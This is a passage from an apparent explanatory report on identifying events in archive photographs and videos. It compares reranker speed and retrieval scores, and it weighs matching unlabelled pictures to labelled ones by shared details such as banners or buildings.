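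RANKVIDEO also has an advantage because the user supplies the event's name. Naming an event from the picture alone is harder. The best model in *Seeing Time* could often give the exact year for well-known subjects, but the year is seldom enough to identify an event.

RANKVIDEO takes about one second per video, so checking 100 videos one at a time takes about 100 seconds, and checking the whole test collection would take 31 hours per query. *How Should We Rerank Multi-Constraint Video Search?* (2026) found that one reranker improved the ranking 2.2 to 2.7 times as much per input token when it checked only the top ten results instead of the top 50. On 2,547 English videos from MultiVENT 2.0, that reranker raised NDCG@10 from 0.749 to 0.820, while another left it almost unchanged at 0.748. The full test collection is 43 times larger, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

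### Pictures with no text or metadata

Most of these methods have nothing to search when a photograph has no caption, article, date or coordinates. The archive can still compare it with photographs of events that have already been identified. If the unlabelled picture shows the same hand-painted banner as a labelled picture of the Glasgow march, the kind of point matching used in *Beyond Vision* might connect them.

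A building that appears in both photographs indicates the same place but not necessarily the same day, and campaigners may carry one banner on several marches. Two people standing next to each other in the same clothes in both would be stronger evidence that the photographs show the same event. The method also needs at least one reliably labelled photograph of the event that shows the same detail, and neither EVENTA nor MultiVENT 2.0 measures how often an archive would have one.

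If no such detail exists, a reranker can't solve the problem either, because it receives the same pixels as CLIP. The archive would have to ask the photographer or whoever sent the picture where and when it was taken.
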